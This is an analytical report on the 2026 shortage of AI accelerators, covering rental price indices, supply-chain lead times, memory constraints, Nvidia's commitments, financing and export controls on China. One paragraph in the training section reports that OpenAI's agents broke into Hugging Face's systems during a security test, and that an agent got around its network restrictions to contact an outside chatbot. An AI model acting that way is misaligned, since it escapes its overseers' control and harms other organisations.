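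The rent for an H100 depends on the length of the contract, the number of chips, the network that connects them and the seller, and most large contracts are private. The firms that publish price indices handle these differences in different ways, so a price from one can't be compared with a later price from another.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand rentals had sold out. In October 2026 the one-year contract rent was 60% higher than a year earlier. The $2.83 figure for February 2026 comes from a different SemiAnalysis index, which blends surveyed contract prices with prices gathered from the market, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

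Two New York companies have figures for newer chips. Ornn tracks short-term, or "spot", rents for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and B300. Liquid Compute's index for the B300 draws on more than 200 data centre companies, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late November prices for four chips from an index it does not name. That index's earlier prices in the table are calculated from the weekly percentage changes.

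| Index | Chip and contract | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100, one year | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Ornn | Blackwell, spot | $2.75 (February 2026) | $4.08 (April 2026) | +48% |
| Liquid Compute | B300, term not given | $4.55 (November 2025) | $7.72 (end of October 2026) | +70% |
| Liquid Compute | B300, term not given | $7.72 (end of October 2026) | $7.19 (late November 2026) | −7% |
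| Unnamed | H100, term not given | $2.89 (21 November 2026) | $2.95 (28 November 2026) | +2% |
| Unnamed | H200, term not given | $6.00 (21 November 2026) | $6.88 (28 November 2026) | +15% |
| Unnamed | B200, term not given | $9.09 (21 November 2026) | $9.52 (28 November 2026) | +5% |
| Unnamed | B300, term not given | $11.51 (21 November 2026) | $10.85 (28 November 2026) | −6% |

Published rents for the same accelerator differ widely between sources. In the last week of November, Liquid Compute's index put the B300 at $7.19 an hour, while another index put it at $10.85. Comparing Liquid Compute's October price with the other index's November price would suggest that rents rose 41% in a month, though both indices show them falling. Prices differ even for the H100, which has been on the market for years. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)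 reported that in mid-October completed rentals at neoclouds were priced at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. S&P Global, a large publisher of commodity prices, began daily assessments of GPU rents on 1 December because buyers found offers so hard to compare, according to S&P Global Energy.

It is clearer that rents are rising than how high they are now, because each of these measures that goes back to 2025 or early 2026 shows a strong increase. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice the original price, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. In India, rents rose by 20% to 70% in a year, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

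The rising rent of the H100 is hard to explain by Nvidia's market power, because the H100 is an old chip that dozens of competing neoclouds already own. If Blackwell chips had been easy to get, customers would have moved to them and H100 rents would have kept falling, as they did in 2024 and 2025. In the spring of 2026, some buyers paid more than the on-demand price at the time to reserve chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although in most rental markets a long commitment gets a discount.

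### Signs of easing in November 2026

In late November SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those H200s to others for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, about a quarter below the $6.53 that Ornn reported for actual transactions, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

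The price cut looks less dramatic beside the other prices from that week. SpaceX had been charging far more for a short rental than either index showed for a B300, and the cut brought its price close to the higher index. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research, a firm of analysts, does not regard the cut as a collapse and thinks SpaceX was lowering small customers' prices towards the rates Anthropic and Google already had.

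Neither company has confirmed that Anthropic will give up the H200s. SpaceX would earn about $2.2 billion a year from them at $5 an hour each, or 6% of the $37 billion a year Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all its capacity is running. Anthropic also has several gigawatts of capacity on order from Amazon, Google and others, and it may just prefer newer chips.

The future of the whole lease is less certain. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that it would not run past the middle of 2027, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, insists that Anthropic wants to rent much more, as IT之家 (2026) reported. The contract could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but from early 2027 it can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has not firmly promised to spend the full amount, so that figure does not prove lasting demand.

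Data centres in Asia have spare capacity because new US rules stopped them from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Their owners tried to find American tenants instead. Chinese developers presumably want the chips as much as ever, but for buyers in the United States the spare capacity acts as extra supply. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, expected it to push prices down for a time.

Falling prices on long contracts are stronger evidence that the shortage is easing, because buyers who expected it to worsen next year would not hold out for a discount now. An anonymous executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, said he had signed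 three- to five-year leases on two models of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already committed to rent.

Kress, who was then also Nvidia's interim chief executive, had said in mid-November that cloud companies were using all the Nvidia capacity they had. She may well have been right despite the reported price falls, since cloud companies can keep their chips rented by cutting rates. Her statement covers chips running in clouds, not servers that dealers had yet to sell. Most of the price falls also came around the time she spoke or later.

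In early December, SemiAnalysis said contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many of these contracts, but denied that demand was weak. Musk replied that rents for large, well-connected clusters were rising "significantly" and that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, according to Investing.com's *Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* (2026).

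Both of them could be right. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over a fast network, so fifty separate blocks of 200 chips can't replace one block of 10,000. Startups with surplus contracts would have small blocks to sell, and by early December brokers were describing such sales, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

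In early December, a company that wanted a few hundred chips could probably get them at the going price, so the shortage was ending for small buyers. Prices were still high, and Liquid Compute's late November price for a B300 was 58% above its level a year earlier. The main evidence that large clusters are still scarce is a claim by Musk, whose company rents them out.

### Does revenue follow compute?

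Friar made the best-known argument that chips limit the AI business in her January 2026 post, "A business that scales with the value of intelligence". She pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had grown in step with its computing power, which she measured by electricity use. She believed that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The last column below shows the ratio of her two figures.

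| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | over $10.5 billion |

The match between revenue and compute is very close, but three data points can't show which caused the other. Revenue would follow compute if OpenAI had customers waiting and could serve them only as new chips arrived. But the table would look the same if OpenAI forecast its revenue and rented chips to suit. Better models could also have raised both, by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for more chips.

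Only part of OpenAI's compute earns money directly. Epoch AI estimates that about half went to research in 2025, and some of the rest served people who use ChatGPT for free. Since OpenAI could have moved some chips from research to serving more customers, it evidently thought the research was worth at least as much.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and $30 billion two months later. Its compute can hardly have tripled in that time. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April that data centres took too long to build and that other buyers had already claimed the electricity available through 2026. The lease with SpaceX came only after this growth. Anthropic must therefore have earned far more from each chip, moved chips from research to customers, or both.

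Anthropic lost some business because it had too few chips. Retool, for example, left and took its money to OpenAI. A lab can lose revenue this way without the industry losing any, so Friar's argument is stronger for a single lab than for AI in general. It holds for the industry only if customers who hit a limit give up on AI or use less of it, and nobody seems to have measured how many do.

Her argument also depends on customers waiting for more compute. Buying compute did not bring revenue to the startups that spent the autumn reselling their leftover capacity. Noah Shinn, who runs the AI assistant Instinct, has said he struggles over whether to buy compute now for 100 million users he doesn't have yet, because the contracts could ruin the company if those users never come. Friar is probably right that more chips would have brought OpenAI more revenue in 2025, but her figures don't show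 how much more, and revenue could stop rising with compute as soon as supply catches up with demand.

### Serving customers or training models

In the spring of 2026, the shortage seems to have hurt service to customers more than training. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to ease the limits on its paying customers. The site is also better suited to serving customers than to training a frontier model, because its mix of GPU types makes training inefficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

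This impression comes partly from what outsiders can see. Thousands of customers complain online when they hit a limit, while a researcher whose experiment has to wait usually complains only to a manager. Researchers at Google, for example, have fought over compute. And Anthropic's customers ran short partly because the company kept most of its compute for itself.

By the end of the year the evidence pointed the other way. If rents rise for large, well-connected clusters and fall for small blocks, training capacity is the scarcer kind, because most work for customers can be split among smaller groups of chips. Musk said in December that SpaceX was desperate to rent capacity for running its Grok chatbot, so that it could train on all of Colossus 2, its newer data centre, except the part it had rented out. He had also reportedly told his engineers to put revenue per GPU ahead of scores on AI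 benchmarks, so it's hard to know how committed he is to this plan.

Labs can move many of their chips between the two uses, so chips for one use shouldn't stay much scarcer than chips for the other. This doesn't apply to chips that suit only one use, like those in Colossus 1, or to small developers. A startup can serve customers by paying for another company's model by the token, but to train its own it needs to rent a cluster for a few weeks, and few sellers offered rentals that short in 2026.

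OpenAI delayed some training in 2026 because it did not trust its safeguards, and more accelerators would not have shortened those delays. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

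## What limits the supply of accelerators, and when could it catch up with demand?

The companies that make accelerators and their parts need years to add capacity, while demand for AI can double within months. The chips that went into service in 2026 came from factories planned for a much smaller market. Many of the factories that companies have started more recently will not produce much until 2028.

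### From chipmaking tools to a working data centre

Nvidia designs accelerators but pays other companies to make them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers, using tools from suppliers such as ASML. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside its stacks of high-bandwidth memory and attaches them to a substrate, a small base that connects them to the circuit board. Once the packages are tested, companies such as Foxconn build them into servers with ordinary processors, networking gear and cooling, and cloud companies install the servers in data centres.

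Epoch AI estimated the lead times for tools, servers and data centres in the table below. TSMC's figure for a new fab (chip factory) comes from Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, a May 2026 article from the Economist. The figure for packaging comes from a September 2026 debate on *The Circuit*, a podcast about the chip industry. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, gave the figure for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

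| Step | Main suppliers | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML | 12–18 months for delivery, about 2 years with installation |
| Processors | TSMC | 2–3 years to build a fab |
| Packaging and substrates | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL, Ibiden, Unimicron | 2–3 years for a new line or plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4–5 years for more wafers |
| Servers | Foxconn and other assemblers | about 6 months for tens of thousands of accelerators |
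| Data centre | Cloud companies and developers | 1–2 years, up to 3 for the largest |

If suppliers coordinate and expand at the same time, the expansion takes about as long as its slowest step. It takes longer if each company waits for the others to go first. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, said in October 2026 that AMD now plans with its suppliers three to five years ahead instead of one or two, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026).

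TSMC's most advanced fabs were running at full capacity in the spring of 2026. The company can get some extra output without a new fab by converting tools from 5-nanometre to newer 3-nanometre chips, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026). Those 3-nanometre chips rose from 25% to 33% of its revenue between the first and third quarters. Larger gains require new plants. TSMC expects to start production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, in Tainan in the first half of 2028 and in Japan during 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

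Packaging plants have to keep up with larger accelerators as well as more of them. Nvidia's Blackwell puts two processors and eight stacks of memory on one substrate, and its newer Rubin chips carry even more components. Fubon Research forecasts that Nvidia will supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. That is growth of only 23% a year, so Nvidia's output of computing power can grow much faster only if each chip becomes more powerful.

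Nvidia has signed contracts to expand packaging, but some of the new capacity may not be ready until 2028 or 2029. Amkor aims to quadruple its output of interposers, which link processor and memory, by the end of 2028. Kinsus plans to more than triple its substrate capacity for Nvidia by the third quarter of 2028, and SPIL's additional packaging lines should be ready by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026).

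Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay servers. The investment bank Nomura said in July that circuit boards, high-end capacitors, power-management chips and optical components were all in short supply, and that shortages would get worse in 2027, according to The Tribune's *AI chip demand stays strong, but component shortages emerge as next challenge*. AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) too. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every twelve GPUs.

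### Memory is the tightest step

In March 2026 Chey said that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand. SK Hynix had about 57% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and by October it had signed long-term agreements covering over half its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Micron had sold more than 75% of its output for the following year by September, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

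Memory prices have risen sharply. High-bandwidth memory is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Bank of America's analysts expected DRAM sales to rise 309% in 2026, according to 龙's *“AI需求可见度”延伸至2028年*. Memory makers can't quadruple their output in a year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory", Manufacturing Dive reported.

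The cost of memory depends on the buyer. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for its newest memory and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. A Rubin accelerator needs 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits, which would cost Nvidia about $6,900 to $7,600. The same amount would cost AMD or Google about $8,500 to $9,400.

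Memory makers can quickly produce more for AI by producing less for phones and computers, and they have already shifted a lot of production this way. Gartner, a research firm, projected in February that PC shipments would fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4% as memory became more expensive. As AI's share of production grows, there is less left to shift, and new factories are slow to add supply. Micron planned to spend more than $25 billion on plant and equipment in fiscal 2026, up from $13.8 billion, but most of the increase is for buildings. Bank of America expects most of the chipmaking tools for those buildings to arrive in 2028.

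Processor wafers could be scarce even though their prices have risen less than memory prices. TSMC's sales were due to grow 44% in 2026, so it can't have raised its prices as much as the memory makers did, but a supplier that keeps its prices down can have just as long a queue of customers.

A shortage of data centres could also replace memory as the main constraint. In May, Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. By October, some commentators feared the opposite. The Week's *Data centers* quotes Chris Bryant of Bloomberg warning that AI companies could have "too many chips and not enough operable server farms", and reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. Many data-centre delays come from power supplies and permits, which a later section covers.

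### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. By then it had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The July figures below come from TrendForce, and the July amount for 2029 and later is the remainder of the $279 billion total. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January of the year they are named for.

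| Fiscal year | Promised by July 2026 | Promised by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 and later | $100 billion | $118 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia attributed the $111 billion rise "primarily" to buying memory several years ahead. If "primarily" means more than half, its new memory contracts came to at least $55 billion in one quarter, close to what TSMC spends on new plant and equipment in a year.

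Nvidia will have far too many parts if its sales fall well short of its forecast. It expects about $130 billion of revenue in the current quarter, which would bring fiscal 2027 to about $420 billion, and it forecasts 75% growth in fiscal 2028. At the gross margin it expects, the products it sells in fiscal 2028 would cost a little over $200 billion to make, and it has already committed to buying $203 billion of supplies that year. If revenue grew by only 35%, Nvidia would need about $157 billion of supplies and have about $46 billion left over. It could save surplus memory for the next year, but that memory would be worth less if the shortage had ended by then.

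Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, reportedly told senior executives in August that he was worried about the volume of wafers and memory the company had agreed to buy, because large cloud companies were trying to move to other accelerators. For now, Nvidia is absorbing higher costs on orders it has already taken, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans to revise its prices in the next fiscal year, and buyers will then pay more of the cost of the memory shortage.

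### Why suppliers hold back

An Economist article in Hindustan Times reported that five hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, planned more than $750 billion of capital spending in 2026, triple the 2024 figure. About 50 manufacturers of chips, tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment had increased theirs by only half and planned to invest less than a third as much as the hyperscalers.

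The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A hyperscaler's capital spending includes the full price of the chips it buys, and Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after direct product costs. When chip prices rise, hyperscalers spend more even if nobody needs another factory. Manufacturers can also get more computing power from the same factory by making better chips. But there is a limit to how much they can increase supply without new plants, and TSMC's capital spending fell from around half of its sales in 2022 to about a third in 2026. In the third quarter it was $13.8 billion out of $46.7 billion, or 30%, according to figures in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

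Manufacturers fear that demand will disappear before their new plants open. Suppose, with invented figures, that a memory maker can build a plant for $20 billion. After running costs, the plant will earn $40 billion over its life if demand holds and $5 billion if it doesn't. The company gains $20 billion in the first case and loses $15 billion in the second, so it should build if the chance of demand holding is above 43%.

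But the new plant's output will also lower the prices the company gets for what its other plants make. If those lower prices cost the company $10 billion when demand is strong, it gains only $10 billion from building, and the plant is worth building only if the chance of strong demand is above 60%. In a market with many competitors, most of the loss from lower prices would fall on rivals, so each company would ignore it. But only three large companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced processors, so these companies would bear more of the loss themselves. Their caution is therefore reasonable, even when their customers together would gain more from a new plant than it costs.

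Past booms give them another reason to be careful. Jay Goldberg, one of the two analysts on *The Circuit*, argues that every boom in the chip industry over 50 years has ended in a glut. The duplicate orders that customers place during a shortage disappear when deliveries speed up. Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, thinks the next downturn will be gentle because memory for AI is no longer a simple commodity, according to 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*. Investors seem less sure. Micron's shares were about 42% below their June record in November, even as Nvidia reserved more and more memory, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Just Raised Its Supply Commitments to $390 Billion, Mostly for Memory* (2026).

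Suppliers are less cautious when someone else takes the risk. Many began their current expansions only after Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies signed strict long-term contracts in late 2025 and early 2026. Nvidia has also prepaid some suppliers, including Amkor, to help them expand. TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $55 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. In October it raised its sales forecast but left this budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was being "prudent" in its plans for 2027, partly because of weak consumer markets. That caution may be sensible for a company that also makes phone chips, but it won't help AI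 developers get chips sooner.

### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of a lab's compute even while investors still want more. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund another. Compute grows 3.2× a year if each tenfold step takes two years, 2.2× if it takes three, and only 1.6× if it takes five.

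Each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds about a year to the lead time, on average. A lab can rent $30 million of GPUs almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. For $3 billion of compute, it probably needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. For $300 billion, the industry needs new fabs. Epoch AI allows four to five years for those, which includes more than construction time.

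When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute and was increasing it by 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lead times to delay this until about 2035. If each tenfold increase added only a single year, the delay would be about two years. The roughly five-year delay therefore depends on waits accumulating from one round of investment to the next. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase.

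OpenAI's spending has since sped up. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Investors have been willing to pay for the next step before seeing the results of the last one. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's leases on data centres in Ohio, the first of which won't be ready before 2028. This is evidence against Epoch AI's assumption about investors, but construction takes just as long. A lab that orders earlier to make up for the delay has to guess demand further ahead.

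### Growing by taking other users' chips

A lab can avoid most lead times by renting existing chips. OpenAI had plenty of room to rent more at the end of 2025, when it had roughly 11% to 14% of the computing power in use. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. About 16 million of these were in use if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million.

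Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used much of it to recommend posts and adverts, and Google rented a lot of its share to cloud customers. This is partly why the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI thinks the remaining users probably include smaller developers, companies that run open models, and people who train models for biology, robotics and images.

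In Epoch AI's example, where the two largest labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share after *t* years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*.

The two labs' share of the world's compute would reach 100% after about five and a half years. In practice they would hit a limit sooner, because other users won't give up all their chips. Meta, for example, uses its chips to select the adverts that earn its money. If other uses keep a third of the world's compute, the two labs would be using all the rest in just over four years.

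After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's supply grows almost that fast. Epoch AI calculates that annual spending on chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

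### Forecasts of when the shortage ends

SK Hynix said in October that memory would be scarce until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). At the other extreme, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reported in November that new manufacturing should ease hardware constraints by late 2027 or early 2028. Bank of America analysts who cover the cloud company CoreWeave made the first forecast in this table, according to Hindustan Times.

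| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | March 2026 | Demand for CoreWeave's services probably exceeds supply through at least 2029 |
| Bank of America | June 2026 | No glut of memory before 2028 |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | Supply short of demand until at least January 2028 |
| Ben Bajarin | September 2026 | Worst shortage in 2027, supply slightly short in 2028 |
| Jay Goldberg | September 2026 | Glut and falling prices after new plants open in 2028 |
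| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Memory short through 2030 |
| TechRadar | November 2026 | Hardware constraints ease in late 2027 or early 2028 |

Some of these forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different products. Memory could stay expensive until 2030 while AI companies get all they need by outbidding phone makers. Nvidia's forecast runs only to the end of its fiscal 2028, eleven months before the end of calendar 2028.

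SK Hynix also has an interest in predicting a long shortage. It is asking customers to sign multi-year contracts, and they are more likely to sign if they expect memory to remain scarce. Nvidia's incentives are mixed because it both buys memory and sells chips that contain it.

The opening dates of new plants are better evidence than any of these statements. TSMC's new fabs in Tainan and Japan, Samsung's next memory plant and much of the new substrate capacity are due in 2028, as is full production at Micron's packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Singapore. Micron's Idaho plant should produce its first chips in mid-2027 but won't start ramping up to full volume until 2028. If demand keeps growing as it has, supply is unlikely to catch up before then, except in parts of the market such as the small blocks of chips whose rents fell in November 2026. Nobody can know yet whether supply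 will match demand or exceed it in 2028, because that depends on how much AI people use then.

### The 2024 forecast of plenty

In *How your business can make the most of abundant computing power* (November 2024), Candelon, Azhar and colleagues predicted that computing power would remain widely available and affordable. Azeem Azhar's research firm, Exponential View, built the forecasting model with a research institute of the Boston Consulting Group. Even assuming moderate growth in supply and very fast adoption by businesses, they calculated that running generative AI models would take only a third of the world's computing power by 2028.

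The forecast was right for almost a year, as rental prices for accelerators fell until the autumn of 2025. But a year and a half after the forecast, AI companies were rationing their products.

The forecast counted only inference, because the researchers expected training to eventually take far less compute than running the models. But OpenAI still devoted about half of its compute to research in 2025. The forecast also treated the computing power that generative AI didn't use as available, when most of it was already being used for something else. Even if generative AI uses a third of the world's computing power in 2028, as the forecast predicted, there could still be a severe shortage.

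The forecast probably underestimated demand more than it overestimated supply. Supply grew quickly in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled. But a prediction of how many businesses would adopt AI could easily miss how much compute each would use once agents worked through long tasks on their own.

### Money as the next limit

Capital spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion. Goldman Sachs expects them to issue about $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and to finance about 35% of their capital spending with debt, according to Okaz's *غولدمان ساكس يحذر*. These hyperscalers account for only about 40% of the AI industry's borrowing, so if that share holds, the whole industry will borrow about $1 trillion in 2027.

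Money already constrains smaller companies. Nvidia has guaranteed payments for newer cloud companies ("neoclouds") and data-centre developers that could not otherwise have afforded its hardware at scale. It also has $32 billion of agreements that guarantee neoclouds a minimum rental income and give Nvidia a share of anything above that.

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for nine buildings in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia may have to pay instead. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect for each building only when that building is ready for use, and that Nvidia's exposure peaks at $105 billion, then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Kress reportedly halved the commitment Nvidia had initially planned. By November 2026 Nvidia had not had to pay anything under its guarantees.

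Nvidia made a profit of $65 billion in its latest quarter, so the full $105 billion would cost it less than two quarters' profit at that rate. But if OpenAI missed its rent because AI revenue fell far short of expectations, cloud companies would presumably be cutting their chip orders too. Nvidia would then owe money on the leases and still have to buy the memory and wafers it had committed to. Suppliers that had expanded without such commitments would have idle factories.

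Construction delays can also hurt borrowers, who owe interest on chips and buildings that aren't yet earning anything. But Goldman Sachs points out that slower building gives demand time to catch up with spending. Bajarin makes a similar argument about factories. He says railways and canals were overbuilt in earlier booms, but the shortage of parts stops AI companies from building as much as they'd like.

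A loss of investor confidence could end the chip shortage sooner than any new factory could. Zavier Wong of the broker eToro says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending. Chip rental prices would fall, but labs that depend on investors would also have less money, so they might not get any more compute than they do now.

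## What do developers with fewer chips achieve?

Since October 2022, the US government has stopped companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers can read the same published research as American ones but have far fewer good chips, so the export controls are a natural experiment. If compute limits progress, Chinese models should lag by an amount that reflects the shortage. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad and learned from American models.

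### The export controls

The first controls covered chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for Chinese buyers. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, replaced its limit on link speed with one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. This change ended legal sales of the H800.

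Chinese companies could still rent time on these chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there took on Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this, due to take effect three days later. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 H100s and reports that data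 centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

A Chinese lab with 750 H100s could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3, a leading model of late 2024, in about five months. Training V3's 2026 successor, V4 Pro, would take almost 17 months if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

BIS claims that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. Chinese labs therefore had some reason to think that renting was legal.

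### China's supply of chips

Chinese companies want far more than 5 million AI chips in 2026 but will get up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Huawei should supply about 1.6 million of the chips they get. Many of these chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, so the shortage of computing power is worse than the shortage in the number of chips.

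Prices also show how badly Chinese companies want better hardware. A rack of Nvidia's B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October. Part of that premium pays sellers for taking a legal risk, but a company that could do the same work on Huawei chips presumably wouldn't pay it.

The Chinese government is responsible for some of the shortage. The United States licenses sales of the older H200 chip case by case, but Beijing has withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China, about triple the price a year earlier.

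Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and ByteDance and Alibaba have sought similar leases. A count of chips inside China therefore understates what its developers can use. Spending on compute is a better measure because it includes rentals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

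### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). American developers have built every model at the top of this index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed those models by an average of 7 months, and that the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

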